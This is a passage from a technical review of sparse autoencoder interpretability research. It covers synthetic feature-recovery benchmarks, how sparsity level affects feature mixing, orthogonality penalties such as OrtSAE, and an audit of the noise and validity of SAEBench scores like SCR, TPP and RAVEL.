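1. Draw a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and turn the feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The target frequencies range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
2. Turn off every child feature whose parent is off, and allow each parent at most one active child. The hierarchy has 128 trees and covers 10,880 features.
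3. Give each remaining feature a strength, and make a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed offset.

On average, 34 features are active on each input. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably have too few latents as well.

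The recovery score pairs each latent with a different feature so that the average similarity is as high as possible. If *f*<sub>π(j)</sub> is the direction of the feature paired with latent *j*, the score for *m* latents is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|d_j \cdot f_{\pi(j)}\right|$$

Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the closest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. If three latents are closest to "red", "red" and "square", uniqueness is 2/3.

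A random dictionary can score well on uniqueness, as it can on measures of overlap. If each of 4,096 random directions were matched to the closest of the 16,384 features, the matches would be spread almost at random and would include about 3,600 different features, for a score of 0.88. Such a dictionary could still be identified by its recovery score, which would be only about 0.15.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. The Matryoshka SAE generally recovered the true features best, despite reconstructing poorly. Its latents also classified those features best, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly and ranked in the middle. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.97, so the features could be read from the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate them.

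The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but recovered the known features poorly. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less variance. The matching-pursuit SAE explained more, but its recovery got worse. Matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary again after each subtraction. When many directions share few dimensions, one of them is usually close to whatever remains, so the search can reduce the error by using latents whose features are absent.

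Studies disagree on how the designs rank. Korznikov's team trained four designs on the same benchmark, with 20 active latents, and measured the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents. TopK scored highest at 0.644, followed by JumpReLU at 0.441, BatchTopK at 0.322 and Matryoshka at 0.309. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include TopK, ranked Matryoshka above both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They gave the Matryoshka SAE an improved auxiliary loss, which reduced its dead latents and raised its scores, so training details may explain part of the disagreement.

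Neither comparison includes an SAE with an orthogonality penalty, and neither does *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trained the same five designs as the original paper. It adds a useful control, an SAE whose decoder directions are shuffled among its latents. Shuffling changes neither the recovery score nor any measure of overlap, even though each latent now adds the wrong direction when it is active.

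The standard version of the benchmark would probably make a method like OrtSAE look better than it is. The benchmark starts with random feature directions, then pushes them further apart with a penalty on squared similarity. A parent feature's direction is unrelated to its children's, so "dog" and "cat" would have no "animal" component in common. OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty therefore could not do the damage that critics expect from it in a real model. Users could make the test fairer by changing the synthetic model to give related features similar directions.

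### Average similarity as a guide to L0

Overlap can still be a useful symptom. In the synthetic tests in *Sparse but Wrong*, average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs on 50 orthogonal features with correlated activity, an average of 11 of which were active on each input. The SAE recovered the features exactly at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, while at 18 many latents were still correct.

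A low L0 causes mixing because some features that are present have no active latent. Suppose that latent *i* is active and feature *j* is present without a latent, and that their features have strengths *m*<sub>i</sub> and *m*<sub>j</sub>. If latent *i*'s direction tilts towards feature *j* by a small amount ε, the squared error in the plane of the two features is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon\,m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

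which initially falls at a rate of 2*m*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>j</sub>. On inputs where feature *j* is absent or has its own active latent, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had 4.88. Anyone comparing the two on reconstruction at that sparsity would reject the correct one.

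Latents that absorb part of the same feature become more similar to each other. If two latents each have a similarity of 0.3 with that feature and share nothing else, their similarity to each other is 0.09. Features that tend to exclude each other mix with the opposite sign, so a "French poetry" latent might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents classified concepts best near that point. Above it, similarity was sometimes flat over a wide range, so the researchers recommend the measure mainly for detecting an L0 that is too low. They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250, but most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The OrtSAE experiments on that layer used 25 to 130, and C²R's main results used 100, so some of the overlap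 that these penalties removed may have come from an L0 that was too low.

Low similarity was informative in these experiments because no term in the loss acted on it directly. A penalty can lower it without removing the mixing. Suppose that "red" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), and that red objects, squares and red squares are equally common. An SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time, and a strong penalty holds their directions at right angles. The two can still turn together by an angle θ. The average squared error is then

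$$\frac{2\sin^2\theta + (1 - \sin 2\theta)}{3}$$

The true directions, at θ = 0, give an error of 0.33. The error is lowest, at 0.20, when θ is 22.5 degrees and the directions are (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92). These directions have a similarity of 0, as the true features do, but each latent mixes "red" with "square". The penalty has removed the similarity between the latents without correcting the low L0 that caused it.

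The researchers also tried using similarity to adjust L0 during training, while the reconstruction loss determined the directions. The method starts with a high L0 and lowers it towards the point where similarity is lowest. Starting low is risky. Toy SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 still had many wrong latents after L0 rose to the correct value of 11. The method worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

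### Crowded latents and stable latents

Lim and colleagues found that the more crowded latents in their TopK SAEs were more likely to be stable, meaning that they reappeared with other seeds. They had expected isolated latents to be the ones that every training run finds. They measured what they call crowding by averaging a latent's cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time.

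Matched latents from different runs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. Agreement was higher among the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than among the most isolated tenth (0.87). This suggests that latents in crowded regions don't match just because they have more directions nearby.

One possible explanation, which Lim's team also suggest, is that isolated latents are often artefacts of initialization. A latent that has learned little stays near its random starting point, and random directions have no close neighbours. If so, low overlap sometimes marks the latents that have learned least. The comparison is between latents in ordinary SAEs, so it doesn't show that a penalty makes latents less stable.

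### Atomic features or no canonical set

Asking whether SAEs find the true features assumes that there is one true set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used stitching to show that small dictionaries lack information that larger ones contain, and their meta-SAE partly decomposed the latents of a large dictionary into simpler parts. These results suggest that no dictionary size gives a definitive list of features.

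Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such variation is compatible with a single true set. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* of *M* feature directions, that the directions are distinct enough for the code to be unique, and that all combinations of *K* features occur with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than *K* active latents. A dictionary with fewer than *M* directions would need at least 2*K* active latents on some inputs.

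Because the strengths vary, one merged direction can't fit every red square, so composition doesn't work as a shortcut. However, the theorem requires exact reconstruction, and a trained SAE can use a sparser code that reconstructs the input with a small error.

A second result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and reconstruct only approximately. If such a dictionary has the right sparsity and a loss close to the best possible, it should contain the most common features, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. The researchers tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors:

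- About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was usually zero and never above 15%.
- In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some parent features disappeared as the dictionary grew and later returned.

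*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* also reports features shared between SAEs trained on different embedding models.

These results count against the strongest form of the doubt, that a larger dictionary replaces the units of a smaller one. The return of parent features is the most distinctive prediction, since Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in wider SAEs. Peng and colleagues stress that recovery works only at the right sparsity, which could explain the difference. But about 30% of the latents did not have matches at every larger size, and vectors for whole texts may behave differently from single-token activations.

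Stability across dictionary sizes, like stability across retraining, can't show that a latent is atomic, because every dictionary may learn the same blend. It also doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about a feature, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the model's computation. The stronger claims require experiments that change the feature and measure the effect.

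Even if the theory is right, the true dictionary need not be the most orthogonal one. The lower half of the restricted isometry property is enough to make the codes unique. It requires any combination of up to 2*K* true directions to be at least γ times as long as its vector of coefficients, for some constant γ between 0 and 1. For two features with cosine similarity ρ, the coefficients (1, −1) give ρ ≤ 1 − γ², which is a limit of 0.75 when γ = 0.5. This excludes near-copies but allows "dog" and "cat" to be separate atomic features with a similarity of 0.5.

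## Benchmarks of usefulness and their noise

Researchers also compare SAEs by how much they help with tasks such as detecting or removing a concept. Overlapping latents ought to make such tasks harder, so an SAE with less overlap should do better.

### Five tasks from SAEBench

Most such comparisons use SAEBench, a suite of eight tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Three of the tests cover reconstruction, absorption and the removal of biology knowledge from a model. The other five test how well the latents separate concepts and how easily people can label them. The team also trained SAEs of seven designs for the suite, 252 in all by Zhang and Wang's count.

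Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, such as French text. Researchers pick the *k* latents whose average activity differs most between French and other text, train a simple classifier on those latents alone, and report its accuracy on new text.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a classifier. Suppose that a classifier learns to recognise doctors from biographies in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman. It can then succeed by recognising men. Researchers find the *N* latents most associated with gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on balanced biographies. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

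$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{removed} - A_{biased}}{A_{fair} - A_{biased}}$$

Here *A*<sub>fair</sub> is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier's accuracy rises from 60% to 69% after the removal, and *A*<sub>fair</sub> is 90%, SCR is 0.3.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) also measures side effects. Researchers train one classifier for each of four professions, then zero out the *N* latents that most affect the "nurse" classifier. If that classifier's accuracy falls by 12 percentage points and the accuracy of the other three falls by an average of 2, the TPP score is 0.10.

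Karvonen's team chose to set latents to zero because it is a strict test. Steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, but removing the concept requires zeroing all of them. Composition should lower both scores, because a merged "female nurse" latent represents both gender and profession. Setting it to zero damages both, while leaving it on preserves the bias.

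RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, researchers copy some latent values, chosen by a learned mask, from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The main score, disentanglement, averages a "cause" score for changing the country and an "isolation" score for leaving the language unchanged.

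Automated interpretation measures how well a latent's written description, such as "math expressions", predicts which new passages activate it. The version that Korznikov and colleagues used for OrtSAE has 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. The scores therefore rank SAEs only against one another, and a high-ranking SAE may still do worse than a simpler method.

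### OrtSAE's scores

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE scored higher than BatchTopK on SCR and slightly higher on TPP, but the Matryoshka SAE scored highest on both. All three were about equal on sparse probing, RAVEL and automated interpretation. Karvonen and colleagues had also found the Matryoshka SAE best on SCR and TPP, using their own SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200.

Korznikov's team give exact SCR scores only for layer 20, at an L0 of 70:

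| SAE | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.144 | 0.060 |
| BatchTopK | 0.308 | 0.103 |
| OrtSAE | 0.322 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka | 0.385 | 0.191 |

OrtSAE's gain over BatchTopK is 0.014 on Gemma and 0.048 on Llama. In both models, the four SAEs rank in the same order on SCR as on absorption. The order differs on nearest-neighbour similarity, where OrtSAE is ahead of Matryoshka. Low absorption may therefore help more with SCR than orthogonal directions do, but four SAEs per model are too few to be sure.

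The abstract, including the ICLR version, reports a 6% improvement in SCR. It is unclear whether this means 6 percentage points (a gain of 0.06) or 6% of BatchTopK's score (a gain of about 0.02, with a baseline near 0.3).

### Five evaluations of the same SAE

Gains of this size could be noise, depending on how much the scores vary by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, audited the five tasks above and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. Chanin measured the noise in each score, followed the scores during training, and compared them with known quality on synthetic data.

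To measure noise, Chanin evaluated one SAE five times, changing only the random seed. The SAE, from Google's Gemma Scope collection, had about 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench fixes the seed at 42 by default, so most users never see this variation.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
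| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
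| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the gap that two SAEs need, with one evaluation each, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the 95% level. If *s* is the standard deviation, the threshold is

$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The factor 2.78 would be 1.96 if *s* were known exactly, but five evaluations give only a rough estimate of *s*.

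TPP is hard to use at small *N*. With ten latents it averaged 0.025, and the same formula gives a threshold of 0.039, which is larger than the score. Sparse probing with one latent, the setting that Karvonen's team emphasise, is also fairly noisy. RAVEL's disentanglement score is steady because its two halves vary in opposite directions. Each half varies by nearly 0.02, but an evaluation that changes more countries also disturbs more languages.

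### Scores that fall during training

A useful score should usually improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, with 50 or 100 active latents, and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement rose steadily. TPP fell in all four SAEs whenever *N* was 50 or more. SCR fell in all four at *N* = 500, and in both BatchTopK SAEs even at *N* = 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

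A falling SCR score may be accurate, since longer training might spread a concept over more latents, for instance through absorption. But anyone who used SCR to decide when to stop training would often choose an SAE that had barely been trained.

Chanin also divided the spread between the four SAEs by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with 20 latents or fewer, and 1.8 for automated interpretation. SCR with so few latents can therefore be used to distinguish very different designs, even if it is unclear what it measures.

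Researchers more often compare close variants of one design, and the scores were much worse at telling those apart. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner levels each training step used, with three seeds per version. Of 34 scores, seven reliably distinguished the versions: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The version explained 9% of the variance in SCR with ten latents, while the training seed explained 45%. A different version scored best on each seed, although that would happen 38% of the time by chance.

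The average rank correlation between scores also fell, from 0.44 across the four very different SAEs to 0.08 across the Matryoshka versions. Someone who compares similar SAEs on enough SAEBench scores is likely to find a score that favours the new method.

### Scores against known quality

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested the tasks on synthetic data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where the true features are known. The test covered 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of L0) and synthetic versions of three tasks. It left out RAVEL and automated interpretation, which need real language. The table shows rank correlations between each task's score and the recovery score, which measures how closely the latents match the true features.

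| Task | Latents used | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.42 / 0.75 / 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but it saturates easily. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

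TPP with ten latents gave no information about recovery. At every setting, TPP tracked quality better on features that the SAE had no room to represent than on those it should have learned. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing between the two groups of features.

Whether a higher SCR score indicates a better SAE depends on *N*, the number of latents removed. With ten latents removed, better SAEs tended to score higher, but with 500 they tended to score lower. Even at ten, an artificial SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR and SAE quality at ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each version had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values mean little, but the wide range is still a reason for caution.

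Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tasks. The evidence for sae-probes is that it has low noise and can distinguish between SAEs during training. The synthetic test used a simpler form of sparse probing, so it supports sae-probes only indirectly.

### Tests that ignore the decoder

One of the audit's controls, described in an appendix, matters for orthogonality penalties. In it, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Another control had random weights and the same L0. In these tests, SCR and TPP used ten latents, and the two probing scores used five.

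| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores depend only on when latents activate, so ruining the decoder leaves them unchanged. OrtSAE's penalty acts on the decoder, so it can affect these scores only if the encoder changes in response. This makes it unsurprising that OrtSAE matches BatchTopK on sparse probing and automated interpretation.

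RAVEL is the only one of these tasks that uses the decoder and has little noise. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored similarly on it, which is evidence against a large practical benefit from more orthogonal directions, at least for editing facts.

RAVEL may miss real differences between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a RAVEL score of 0.657 for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 0.641 for one trained on 500 million. On sparse probing with one latent, the SAE trained on more data scored higher, at 0.805 against 0.756. These SAEs had an L0 of about 1,300 to 1,400, far above the usual range, so the result may not carry over to OrtSAE.

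### The SCR gain after the audit

The threshold that applies to OrtSAE's SCR gain depends on how many latents the researchers removed, which the text of *OrtSAE* doesn't state. SAEBench's main results use 20, while the audit treats 10 as standard. The choice has a large effect on the score. For the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia's benchmark page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an SCR of 0.28 with 10 latents removed and 0.37 with 20.

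With 10 or 20 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference in the audit is about 0.031. OrtSAE's gain of 0.014 on Gemma is less than half of that. Its gain of 0.048 on Llama is larger than 0.031 but would be below the 0.063 threshold for 50 latents removed. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a JumpReLU SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whereas the gains are for BatchTopK-based SAEs on layer 20. Chanin also tested an SAE on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, for which SCR was less noisy. The same formula gives that SAE a threshold of at most 0.028 for any number of latents removed, so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the Llama gain.

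Repeating the evaluation would help with Gemma. With five evaluations of each SAE, the audit's formula gives a threshold of about 1.5*s*, or 0.012, just under the observed gain. (The paper itself states 1.0*s*, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The thresholds cover evaluation noise but not differences between training runs. Among the Matryoshka versions, those differences explained far more of the variance in SCR than the design did. Korznikov's team reports no repeated runs, so a favorable random seed could explain either gain.

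A small gain in SCR could also arise if the penalty merely slowed learning. In Chanin's BatchTopK SAEs, SCR with ten latents fell by the equivalent of 0.016 to 0.033 per 500 million training tokens, the length of OrtSAE's training. Slower learning could therefore raise SCR by about as much as OrtSAE did on Gemma. Nobody has tested whether this happened, but SCR curves from training would show it.

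The small TPP gains are even weaker evidence because TPP is noisy and tracks quality poorly. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR is more secure. It leads BatchTopK by 0.077 on Gemma and 0.088 on Llama, and OrtSAE by 0.063 and 0.040, all above 0.031. Karvonen's team also found it ahead with separately trained SAEs. However, the synthetic data provide only mild evidence that a higher SCR indicates a better SAE for ten latents, and evidence against this for 100 or more.

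### Other methods judged by the same scores

The evidence for several other methods that aim to reduce overlap or absorption comes partly from SCR and TPP. *SoftSAE* (2026), which adapts the number of active latents to each input, uses both to support its claim that it separates features well, and reports results comparable to Matryoshka's. *Aligned Training* uses SCR as its test of practical usefulness. SCR and TPP are also part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, as two of the five SAEBench tests on which those SAEs came first.

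The results in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) are less exposed to benchmark noise. The paper uses random masking during training to reduce absorption, and reports better sparse probing at every sparsity level as well as gains on SCR and TPP. More masking reduces absorption further but worsens reconstruction.

A score gap above the noise threshold doesn't establish that one SAE design is better than another. Zhu et al. compare TopK with AbsTopK, which lets one latent represent two opposite directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, AbsTopK scores 0.27 on SCR against 0.20 for TopK, and 0.73 on RAVEL against 0.70. On layer 14, AbsTopK still leads on SCR, but TopK leads on RAVEL, with 0.74 against 0.71. Both RAVEL gaps are several times the audit's threshold of 0.004, so they are probably real differences between those particular SAEs. But they favor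 different designs, so they don't show which is better at editing facts.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

Many of the scores depend strongly on L0, so an SAE can score better in a comparison at one setting just because it is more or less sparse. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves. The OrtSAE experiments did roughly this on layer 12 but used a single L0 on layer 20.

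Each design also needs several training seeds, as in Jin and colleagues' tests of C²R. Evaluating one SAE repeatedly takes less compute than retraining, but it can't replace it.

Comparisons should also use equal compute. Korznikov's team matched the number of training tokens instead, although OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty adds training time. At equal compute, the BatchTopK baseline could train on about 11% more tokens than the faster OrtSAE configuration, which uses 8 chunks.

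The tasks should test both the SAE's encoder and its decoder. Sae-probes is the best available test of when latents activate, and RAVEL is the steadiest test of what they add to the model. Researchers who still report SCR should state how many latents they removed and give results for several numbers, since the ranking of SAEs can change with the number removed. The absorption score needs a separate audit because much of the case for OrtSAE and Matryoshka SAEs rests on it. Chanin left it out because it diagnoses one fault instead of measuring overall quality.
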